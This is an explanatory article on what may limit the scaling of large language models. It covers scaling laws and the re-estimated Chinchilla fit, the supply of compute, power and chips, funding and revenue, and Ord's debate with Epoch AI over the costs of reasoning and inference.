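# What will limit the scaling of large language models, and how well S-curves forecast it

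## What a scaling wall would be

A large language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of a passage. The models behind today's chatbots and coding assistants improved largely because developers made them bigger, trained them on more text and used more computation. This is called scaling. A scaling wall is the point after which developers no longer add resources at the usual rate, or doing so no longer brings the usual gains. Hardly anyone expects scaling to continue forever, but people disagree about what will end it, when, and whether the shape of past growth helps predict the end.

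Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A word came to about 1.4 tokens in the web text used for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the study that made scaling famous. A model's parameters are adjustable numbers that set the strengths of the connections between its artificial neurons. During training, the model predicts the next token, and an algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right answer more likely next time.

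Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to process and about four more to calculate the corrections to the parameters, so a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text needs roughly C = 6ND operations. Training Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^23 operations. The largest runs have probably passed 10^26, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*, and compute for the biggest models has grown about fivefold a year.

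Developers spend compute in three places. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a very large text collection. This occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The variety that matters most here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check, such as a unit test or a known solution, determines whether an answer earns the reward. The check is called the verifier. In other kinds of training, the verifier may be a person or another model.

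The last place is inference, the computation used each time somebody runs the finished model. Answering a question used to take little compute, but the amount rose once developers trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Bengio and colleagues credit these later stages with a growing share of recent gains, while noting that more pretraining compute still helps.

### The scaling law

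A scaling law is an empirical formula that gives a model's prediction error, or loss, as a function of its size, training data or compute. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens and measured in nats. A loss of 3 nats corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 20 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 2 nats to choosing among about seven.

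Kaplan and colleagues found that when they divided compute (C) sensibly between model size and text, the loss fell in proportion to C^-0.05. At that rate, doubling the compute cuts the loss by about 3.4 percent, and halving the loss takes 2^20, or roughly a million, times the compute. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), read the same figure off the original graph, where the loss drops from 6 to 3 as compute increases by six powers of ten. He later told 80,000 Hours that this was "a pretty bad scaling relationship". A developer who wants to cut the loss by the same percentage every year has to increase compute exponentially. Even at fivefold annual growth, a millionfold increase takes more than eight years.

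The 2020 curve had an obvious defect, which its discoverers pointed out themselves. It heads towards zero, and no model can predict text perfectly, because people do not write predictably. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, and E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the added loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^b is the added loss from training on only D tokens. These two terms shrink as models and datasets grow, while E is constant.

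In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart, partly by reading the colours of the dots, and found that the original constants did not fit them. The 2022 team had averaged the fitting errors instead of summing them, which made the fitting software stop early, and had rounded the published exponents too coarsely.

| | 2022 fit, unrounded | 2024 re-estimate |
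|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| a | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| b | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |
| Best tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

The corrected formula gives about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the ratio Hoffmann's team used to train Chinchilla, as well as the result of their two other methods. Their original formula gave 70. The individual constants are still uncertain, with a standard error of nearly 1,300 on B.

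With the new constants, Chinchilla's loss is about 1.97 nats, of which 1.82 is the floor, so no amount of compute could halve the loss. Halving the 0.16 above the floor would take about 49 times the compute by the same constants, far less than a million times. The million-fold figure is for halving the whole loss on a curve without a floor, which people who quote it seldom mention. On both curves, every step still requires multiplying the compute, and on the later curve each halving also removes fewer nats than the last. Those smaller reductions may still be useful, as Kaplan and colleagues suggested that even a small move towards the floor might represent a large improvement in quality.

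The formula also shows how to divide a compute budget. The 2020 advice was to put most new compute into size, so that ten times the compute would mean 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow at the same rate. They tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla performed clearly better. Parameters and text should grow equally because a and b are nearly equal, which keeps the best ratio of tokens to parameters almost constant, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives. A hundred times the compute then calls for about ten times the text. Chinchilla's smaller size also made it cheaper to run, so a developer who expects heavy use has a reason to train a smaller model on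 more than 20 tokens per parameter.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Forethought cites estimates that physical compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which together make twelvefold growth in effective compute. Ord objects that better algorithms only reduce the physical compute each step needs, and that each step still needs a multiple of the compute used for the one before.

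### The measures of progress

Scaling laws predict loss, which cannot fall below E, the irreducible loss. Loss also depends on how a developer splits text into tokens, so it is hard to compare across models. Most public claims about progress use other measures.

Benchmark accuracy is the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly. It cannot exceed 100 percent, and errors in the answer key may keep it lower. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) observes that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. To address this, it proposes a method that became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research institute Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. The method places model capability and test difficulty on one scale and uses an S-shaped curve to relate the gap between them to accuracy. A model whose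 capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent. On a test of standard steepness, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73 percent, two units above it 88 percent, and three units 95 percent. Equal steps in capability therefore add 23 points, then 15, then 7. Accuracy flattens near the top of a test even when capability improves steadily, so a flattening curve is not by itself evidence of a wall.

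METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. Ho and colleagues found that one extra unit on their capability scale corresponded to a time horizon about 40 times longer, though the fit was loose and some models were far from the fitted line. Neither the time horizon nor the ECI has a built-in maximum, but the tests used to calculate them do. For example, a suite with no week-long tasks cannot measure a week-long horizon.

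### Four claims in one word

Talk of a "wall" conflates four claims: the scaling law breaks, the inputs stop growing, the gains are no longer worth the money, and the gains stop carrying over to useful work. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support another.

If the law broke, larger models would have a higher loss than the formula predicts. As the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus stressed in Fortune (2025), scaling laws are observations that might stop holding, just as Moore's law arguably did for chips. Kaplan and colleagues predicted the first breakdown when they introduced the laws. They noticed that two of their curves would contradict each other at around 10^24 operations, give or take a factor of ten, and guessed that models might by then have extracted everything reliable that text contains. The largest training runs have since used about a hundred times that many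 operations. The contradiction arose because the original training recipe added text too slowly, and the 2022 recipe adds it faster.

Newer papers find subtler problems with the formulas used to predict loss. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) shows that the Chinchilla formula fits its own data well but predicts larger runs less accurately as the gap in compute widens. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula, which cut the error of the furthest extrapolation to about a sixth on one selection of training runs but barely improved on Chinchilla when fitted to the full set. These errors alone don't show that scaling has hit a wall, because a formula can mispredict a bigger model's loss while loss keeps falling.

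The inputs could stop growing while the law holds perfectly. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, predicts that the laws will survive another hundredfold or more of compute, but that funding for training will mostly level off around 2029–2031. Slower growth alone would disappoint people used to the old pace. Making models one hundred times larger every two years requires computing capacity to grow tenfold each year. An analyst quoted by Transformer, a publication on AI, called that unrealistic, but thought the same increase every three years, with fivefold annual growth, was feasible.

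Price is a separate matter. GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the compute for a frontier training run costs around $500 million, and that the next generation will cost $1–10 billion. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, treats diminishing returns as a growing practical burden that depends on both the exponent and how efficiently hardware turns into useful training. But a small reduction in loss can still bring a good financial return. Ord is sceptical about the curve, but grants that the money a model earns might rise much faster than its technical scores, which would give investors good reason to continue.

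Finally, models could keep improving on every measure but stop becoming more useful. Bengio and colleagues warn that a 90 percent score on a programming benchmark does not mean a model can build working software. The tasks used to measure time horizons also leave out much of what makes real jobs hard, such as incomplete information and coordination with others. Conversely, a model may gain a new ability that a smooth fall in loss does not reveal.

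The debate over scaling in late 2024 suffered from this confusion. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued, and sceptics took this as proof that deep learning was hitting a wall. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying "There is no wall", but he didn't specify which wall he meant. *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, a reply from the think tank CFG, made the more useful point that pretraining is only one part of development. Sutskever could therefore be right about pretraining even if the sceptics were wrong about deep learning as a whole.

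### What could cause one

The economic limit is the point at which developers can no longer get or afford more compute as fast as they have been adding it. It depends on chips, electricity, construction, and how much customers and investors are willing to pay.

The data limit exists because people have written a finite amount of useful text. Once developers have used it all, they have to reuse it, generate synthetic text or find other kinds of data, and each of these may improve a model less than new human writing would.

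The verification limit concerns the ability to tell good outputs from bad ones at scale. RLVR works when answers can be checked easily and reliably, as in much of mathematics and programming, but it helps less when an expert needs a week to judge an answer.

At any given time, one of the three is the binding constraint that sets the pace, and relaxing either of the others changes little. The scaling law gives a small example. If the training data stays at Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens while the number of parameters grows without limit, the re-estimated formula gives a loss that falls from 1.97 nats towards 1.89 but no lower. More text would lower it further, until something else ran short.

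## How long compute and funding can keep growing

The economic limit is partly physical, set by the supply of chips and electricity, and partly financial. In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated how much that supply could grow by 2030. Enough time has passed to compare part of that forecast with what companies have built.

The largest training runs of mid-2024 used about 5 × 10^25 operations, and training compute had been growing about fourfold a year. Six more years at that rate would bring the largest runs to 2 × 10^29 operations, roughly 10,000 times the compute behind GPT-4 and a jump comparable to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch's researchers examined four possible limits on a run of that size: electrical power, chip production, training data, and latency (the unavoidable delays inside a large cluster of chips).

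For each one, they projected the supply in 2030, largely from the plans of manufacturers and utilities. They then estimated how much of it one company could devote to a single run and converted that into operations. They assumed that one company could get 10 to 40 percent of the available power or chips, and that a run would last two to nine months. Most of the inputs were uncertain, so they gave each a range and simulated many combinations.

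| Constraint | Supply available to one developer in 2030 | Largest possible run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | text, images and video | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | two to nine months of training time | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

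The H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time, and researchers still use its computing power as a unit. Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030, and that electricity would run short first and chips second. The researchers left largely open whether anyone would pay for such a run.

### Chips, power and delay

A run of that size would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer could get at most a fifth of production, the world would have to make about 100 million. Nvidia was forecast to ship at most two million H100s in 2024. The bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two. Making the processors was not a bottleneck, because two million H100s would take up only about 5 percent of the relevant production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company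 that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. TSMC was already more than doubling its packaging capacity, from about 15,000 wafers a month in December 2023 to about 34,000 in December 2024.

This diagnosis has held up well. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies packaging and memory as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025. Memory's share of the cost of an AI chip's components has risen from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reported that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026 and that customers were still asking for more.

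Power was harder to forecast. The estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needs up to 1,700 watts, including cooling, networking and other equipment, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations would be 5,000 times larger. But the researchers expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or around 6 gigawatts. All US data centres together were using an average of about 20 gigawatts.

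Few sites could supply 6 gigawatts, but a training run can be split across several, because they only have to exchange results after each batch of training text. The researchers expected US data-centre capacity to grow from about 40 to 90 gigawatts by 2030, with 60 of those going to uses other than AI. If the best-placed company got a third of the remaining 30 gigawatts and put 80 percent of its share into one run, that run would have about 8 gigawatts.

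Even if developers paid for their own gas plants, power would cost only about 40 percent as much as the chips in 2030. But money alone cannot speed up the supply of power much. A gas or solar plant takes less than two years to build, while a new transformer can take two years to arrive, a grid connection takes five on average, and a transmission line takes about ten.

Latency is a more distant limit. A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer has to wait for the one before it. Epoch AI put the minimum delay at about 110 microseconds per layer for every batch, even when the cooperating chips sit in one server. Developers can put more text in each batch, but past a certain size, adding more improves the model little. On these assumptions, developers could train a model of about 700 trillion parameters in nine months. Spreading the work over many servers adds further delays, which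 Epoch AI's range in the table takes into account. The bottom of that range is about 15 times the 2030 target, or two more years of fourfold annual growth. Sending signals between distant sites adds little delay. Two trips around an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre take 110 milliseconds, which permits about 240 million updates to the model in 300 days.

### What companies have built since

The main forecast is difficult to check directly because developers now publish so little about their models. Fourfold annual growth from mid-2024 would put the largest training run at about 10^27 operations by late 2026. The largest known run is for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 operations, while the forecast implied roughly 2 × 10^26 for that date. So the forecast was too low for 2025, and nobody outside the companies knows whether it is right for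 2026. Epoch AI now puts growth since 2020 at fivefold a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four to six.

Epoch AI's list of record-breaking data centres starts with a Google site that had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024 and reaches 760,000 at Meta's Prometheus in May 2026. The record has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, had about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity by the spring of 2026, already within the range the 2024 study gave for 2030.

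If the record kept doubling every seven months, one site would hold 20 million H100-equivalents in early 2029. Companies plan slightly slower growth. The largest site on the list for January 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million, which implies a doubling about every eight months. At that pace, one site would still hold 20 million before 2030, provided that the plans don't slip.

The world's supply of computing power is growing more slowly than the largest site's. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. The 2024 study projected that the number of chips would grow by 30 to 100 percent a year and their speed by 44 percent, which together imply growth of 1.9 to 2.9 times a year. The measured rate is well within that range. The newest data show some signs of a further slowdown,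 but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Training runs can grow fivefold a year while the supply of chips grows only 2.5-fold if each run takes a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, projected that the largest models of 2030 would use 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time, while the world's installed capacity grew only 2.3-fold a year. This was possible because a single run used only about 2.5 percent of installed capacity. With fourfold annual growth in training compute, that share would reach 40 percent after five years, and with fivefold growth it would exceed 100 percent. Longer runs would reduce the share, since a run that lasts twice as long needs half the chips, but developers are unlikely to continue a run for more than a year while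 algorithms keep improving.

The same arithmetic applies to whole companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Recommendation systems, image and video models, smaller developers and cloud customers used much of the rest. If the two companies quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80 percent within five. If the stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, the rate it would reach if sales kept growing at their current pace, their share doubles in a year and a half.

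Once the leading developers use most of the available compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total supply. The largest cloud companies' capital expenditure (capex), which is their spending on lasting assets such as buildings and chips, has been growing by about 70 percent a year. If a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, that spending pays for compute to grow about 2.4-fold a year, close to the measured rate of 2.5-fold. For compute to grow fourfold a year, capex would have to rise 2.9-fold every year. Starting from the $1 trillion that Epoch AI suggests for 2027, capex would reach about $8 trillion in 2029, or around 7 percent of current annual world output. Epoch AI thinks growth like that is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

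### The price of the next runs

If training compute grows fivefold a year and compute per dollar grows 1.4-fold, spending has to grow by 5 / 1.4, or about 3.6 times a year. Starting from a $1 billion run, the low end of Bengio and colleagues' estimate for the next generation, a run four years later would use 625 times the compute and cost about $160 billion.

This result is sensitive to its assumptions:

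| Training compute per year | Compute per dollar per year | Spending per year | Cost after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | 1.4× | 3.6× | $163 billion |
| 5× | 1.3× | 3.8× | $219 billion |
| 4× | 1.4× | 2.9× | $67 billion |
| growth in spending measured up to 2024 | | 2.5× | $39 billion |

The last row comes from Epoch AI, whose 2024 study found that spending on training runs had grown only 2.5-fold a year. Developers can save money with cheaper chips or by getting more compute from the same hardware. For example, an H100 does about twice as many operations per second at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit. But a developer can make that switch only once, so further savings have to come from elsewhere.

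A training run also costs less than the cluster it uses, because the cluster lasts for years and does other work. Epoch AI projected that the largest runs of 2030 would use clusters worth about $200 billion, but that developing an individual model would cost billions. If a company rents the cluster, the owner still has to raise the $200 billion.

The $160 billion run would use 625 times the compute and, according to the re-estimated Chinchilla formula, remove about two thirds of the loss that training can still remove. Nobody knows how much customers would pay for that improvement.

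### Whether revenue can keep up

Suppose a developer spends half its revenue on serving customers, salaries and smaller experiments, and the other half on one large run a year. A $160 billion run would require $320 billion in annual revenue. Bloomberg Opinion reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had told investors its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, equivalent to $67 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow a little less than fivefold in four years to reach $320 billion, which does not seem unreasonable for a company that grew about tenfold in 2025.

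The growth in spending is harder to sustain than the amount. One year later, the run costs about $580 billion and the developer needs well over $1 trillion in revenue. Revenue has to grow as fast as the run's cost, 3.6-fold a year or about 37 percent a quarter, to keep the run at the same share of revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew by around 50 percent in the third quarter, after growing by 140 percent in a quarter earlier in the year. That is still fast enough, but another slowdown half as large as the last would make it too slow. *AI in 2030* assumed that developers' revenue would keep tripling each year, which is too slow to keep pace with the fivefold case.

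Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute quadruples each year and OpenAI's triples. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, about 60 percent of its revenue for the quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Press reports in the spring had put the second-quarter bill at about $6 billion. If they were right, the bill grew faster than revenue over the summer. Still, the company is in a much better position than in 2025. Its optimistic projection for that year was a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected.

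Most of the construction money comes from a few much larger firms. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the capex of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle at $156 billion in the first quarter of 2026, on course for $770 billion for the year and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) gives nearly $700 billion for 2026. Some of this pays for leases, power contracts and maintenance rather than new computing power. Until recently these firms could pay for everything with cash from their existing businesses. In June Epoch AI calculated that their capex would overtake that cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that they would have to borrow, sell shares or use up their savings.

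Some of these figures are more reliable than others. The cloud companies are publicly listed, and auditors check their annual accounts, though not usually their quarterly ones. Anthropic's quarterly revenue and compute bill are unaudited, and so is the loss it projected for 2025. The "run rates" that AI companies announce are also unaudited. Companies calculate them by scaling up a recent month's or quarter's revenue to a full year, on the assumption that customers will keep buying. Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, but it did not receive $30 billion in those months. The $50 billion that OpenAI expected to spend on compute in 2026 is a plan, which its president, Greg Brockman, disclosed in testimony.

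### The argument over returns

Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, argues that the spending will never pay for itself. He reasons that the leading developers use similar techniques and data, so none of them can stay ahead for long, and competition forces prices down while training gets more expensive. He cites a report that Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models cost $10 billion to develop, though his source is a social media post. He adds that the models are still too unreliable to give most businesses a good return. He also points out that the share prices of Nvidia, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave fell by 29, 35 and 54 percent over the six months to mid-November 2026.

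Independent sources support parts of this. Bloomberg Opinion cites a survey of 200 companies in which cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, made up more than a third of AI use, up from 23 percent a year earlier. Microsoft and Meta have cut their use of Claude to save money. Meanwhile, OpenAI and Anthropic are expected to spend $1.3 trillion on computing by the end of 2030. The *International AI Safety Report* also warns of a gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work, which is another reason to doubt that better models will automatically earn more.

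Marcus has made this argument since August 2023, and he admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. Revenue has also grown far more than his prediction of a "dud" would suggest. In 2024, Epoch's researchers suggested that investors might be convinced if a model like GPT-5 earned more than $20 billion in its first year. Anthropic alone now takes in almost that much in a quarter. However, high revenue doesn't show that AI companies are profitable, and falling share prices are compatible with either side being right, because investors can lose money on a technology that customers find useful.

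The other reply is that customers want more compute than they can get. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates both supply and demand. It models how quickly Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, could run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, and corrects the results using 111 real tests of Kimi K2.6's predecessor. The chips could produce about 20 billion output tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for requests of 128,000 tokens, which are more typical of AI agents working through large amounts of code. The paper puts demand between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, based partly on how much engineers at Apple and Meta use AI.

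Supply grows about 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold, so demand should eventually overtake supply, but the timing is very uncertain. If requests are short and demand is at the low end, supply is 100 times what customers need and the gap takes about four years to close. If requests are long and demand is at the high end, customers already want eight times what the chips can produce. The researchers warn that they don't know how large the models behind current demand are. Token counts are also a poor guide to income, because the price of a token has been falling.

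Rental prices are better evidence because they are what customers actually paid. Epoch AI noted that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, which would be surprising if companies had overbuilt. But the most likely cause was buying by Anthropic and OpenAI, which were spending investors' money as well as revenue from customers. The increase therefore shows that developers want more compute, but not that the people who use their products will cover the cost.

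### How a funding stop differs from a shortage

Physical shortages build up slowly and are usually easy to see. Anyone can look up how many packaging lines TSMC is building or how long the queue for a grid connection is. Prices rise, deliveries take longer, and growth slows to the rate allowed by the scarcest part, such as electrical transformers, regardless of investor sentiment.

Funding can disappear within days, for reasons unrelated to chips or models. Nvidia has provided more than $100 billion in investments and other financial backing to AI companies, including some of its own customers, according to NDTV's *The Bank Of Nvidia Is Becoming More 'Disciplined', 'Rigorous'*. Neoclouds, companies such as CoreWeave that borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent them out, are among those with most to lose if that backing ends. On 12 November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped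 down after reports about his private life. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's exit jolts tech world, raises AI concerns* (Banerjee, 2026) reported that investors immediately asked whether Nvidia would keep financing its customers, although demand for chips had not changed. One investment manager told Banerjee that much of the industry's debt could be financed only because of Nvidia's support.

The fear eased later that month, when the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that demand was accelerating and that Nvidia would still support selected customers. Shares in the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius rose more than 10 percent in after-hours trading, according to Mint's *Nvidia’s ‘selective’ funding*. Credit still tightened. Kress wanted borrowers to have customers lined up for the chips they were buying, and she warned that some guarantees would lapse if data centres ran late or failed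 to find other finance, as Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s Interim CEO Has a Tough Challenge* described. By then, CoreWeave's shares had fallen more than 70 percent from their peak, and its bonds were trading at distressed prices.

In August, Epoch AI concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. Events in November did not disprove this, since Nvidia reported record results and no leading developer is known to have cancelled a training run for lack of money. But they showed that much of the construction depends on one company's willingness to use its credit to back others.

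Even a real stop would not shrink the supply of compute, because the installed chips would keep working. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, so about two thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. If spending had stayed flat from then on while compute per dollar improved 1.4-fold a year, the stock would have grown about 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second. Developers could keep training new models, but the largest runs would no longer grow as fast.

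Lenders can also resume lending, and half-finished buildings and grid connections will still be there when they do. After the dot-com crash, the fibre-optic cables that had ruined many investors eventually came into use. A longer pause in lending does longer-lasting damage. If nobody orders factories and transmission lines in a bad year, there will be too few of them several years later, when funding may have returned.

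## Whether longer reasoning costs too much

A developer pays for a training run once and can spread the cost over everyone who uses the model, but it pays for inference at every use. Suppose training costs $1 billion and the model answers 100 billion questions, at one cent of computation each. Training adds another cent per answer, or a tenth of a cent if customers ask ten times as many questions. If the developer instead improves the answers by letting the model reason 30 times as long, each answer costs 30 cents of computation, however many customers there are. A few answers, such as a mathematical proof that anyone can then read, need to be paid for only once, but most requests need fresh computation.

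In a series of essays, Toby Ord argued that progress increasingly depended on inference because the easy gains from training were running out. He expected this shift to slow AI progress.

### Ord's reading of the o1 charts

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published two charts of the model's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. One showed accuracy rising with more reinforcement learning, and the other with more inference per problem. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but the scales were logarithmic, and Ord judged that each covered about a hundredfold increase. Over that range, extra inference raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent, while reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent.

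The training line is therefore about half as steep, so the same gain takes about twice as many powers of ten. A hundredfold increase is two powers of ten, so going from 20 to 80 percent through training alone would take four, or about 10,000 times the compute. Extending a straight line through Ord's rounded percentages gives about 4,000 times, and using an S-shaped curve like the one behind the ECI gives about 11,000.

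Ord found some confirmation in later models. On another version of the AIME, a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning across o1 and its successor o3 raised accuracy from about 26 to 88 percent. o3 had roughly ten times as much of this training as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3's performance. On two other benchmarks, o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. That fits the pattern if GPT-5 had ten times o3's reinforcement learning, but Ord inferred that figure from the pattern itself.

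Reinforcement learning was still good value at first because developers had spent so little on it. In Ord's illustration, it adds 1 percent to the cost of pretraining for o1 and 10 percent for o3. Training o3 therefore costs only about 9 percent more than training o1, while getting the same improvement from inference would triple the cost of serving every customer. But once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total training cost 5.5 times as large. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 suggested that the company had already reached this point.

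Ord then considered what it would take to repeat the jump from one GPT generation to the next, which he says took about 100 times the pretraining compute. He cites estimates that 1,000 times the inference compute gives a similar boost. By his rule, getting that boost from reinforcement learning would take a million times the compute, which nobody could afford once reinforcement learning is already a large part of the training bill. Models could still use more inference compute, but customers would pay for it with every request.

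He expected a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing" only from 2027, because he thought companies could still afford one or two more tenfold increases in reinforcement learning. He also warned that METR's time horizons might still keep rising, because METR doesn't limit spending when it looks for a model's best performance. Rising time horizons in 2027 would therefore not refute him without evidence of what the work cost.

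### What an hour of an agent's work costs

Longer tasks need more tokens, just as they take people more hours, so a rising cost per task is not in itself a bad sign. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord therefore calculated an hourly cost. He divided the cost of running a model on a task at the model's 50 percent time horizon by the hours a skilled human would need for that task.

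METR published a chart showing how several models' time horizons rose as it let the models spend more. At first, each extra dollar raised the time horizon by more than the one before, but later the curves flattened. Ord found each model's cheapest hourly rate, which ranged from 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3. Human software engineers cost about $120 an hour.

Hourly rates were much higher near the models' limits. Grok 4's rose to $13 where its curve began to flatten. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, or $525 per attempt, compared with $180 for a person. Half of those attempts fail, so if a customer could recognise failures for free and try again, each success would cost about $1,050 on average.

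Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord called moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. The evidence is weaker than "moderate" suggests, because he had only a handful of models, did not calculate a correlation, and did not plot costs against release dates. METR had also estimated the prices of OpenAI's models from those of o1, and Ord suspected that the true costs might be several times lower. If o3's true cost were a third of the estimate, an attempt would cost about the same as the human.

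### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this. It agrees that more inference is often more cost-effective than more reinforcement learning for a task a model can already solve with enough thinking. It also agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs productive, and that customers pay for those outputs each time they use the model.

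However, reinforcement learning also lets models complete tasks that their predecessors could not complete with any amount of inference, so a customer who pays for a long answer from a new model may be getting something the old one could not have produced. METR (2026), in a note on measuring agents' ability, cites a comparison of model generations that also found this. Newer models improved mainly because they could do more tasks, and more reliably, and less because they used fewer tokens.

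Epoch AI's first objection is that the 10,000-fold figure rests on very little data. The axes have no numbers, the slopes come from a few points, and small details of a training method can change the slopes. One study of reinforcement learning, at far smaller scales than o1's, found that a better algorithm gave more than twice the slope of a common older one. Doubling the slope of Ord's training line would cut his 10,000 to 100, the same as for inference. OpenAI also had little reason to make this training efficient while it was a tiny part of the budget, and Epoch AI thinks better algorithms and more varied tasks have probably improved the slope since. It offers no measurement from a frontier model, though, so today's slope could be anywhere between Ord's and double that.

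The other objection is that Ord compared models at their launch prices. Developers can then lower costs by training a small model to imitate a large one's reasoning (distillation), teaching models to reason more concisely, serving each token more efficiently, and buying better chips. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

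Its example is FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27 percent of them. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the cost of reaching that score fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year, which is at the bottom of Epoch AI's range.

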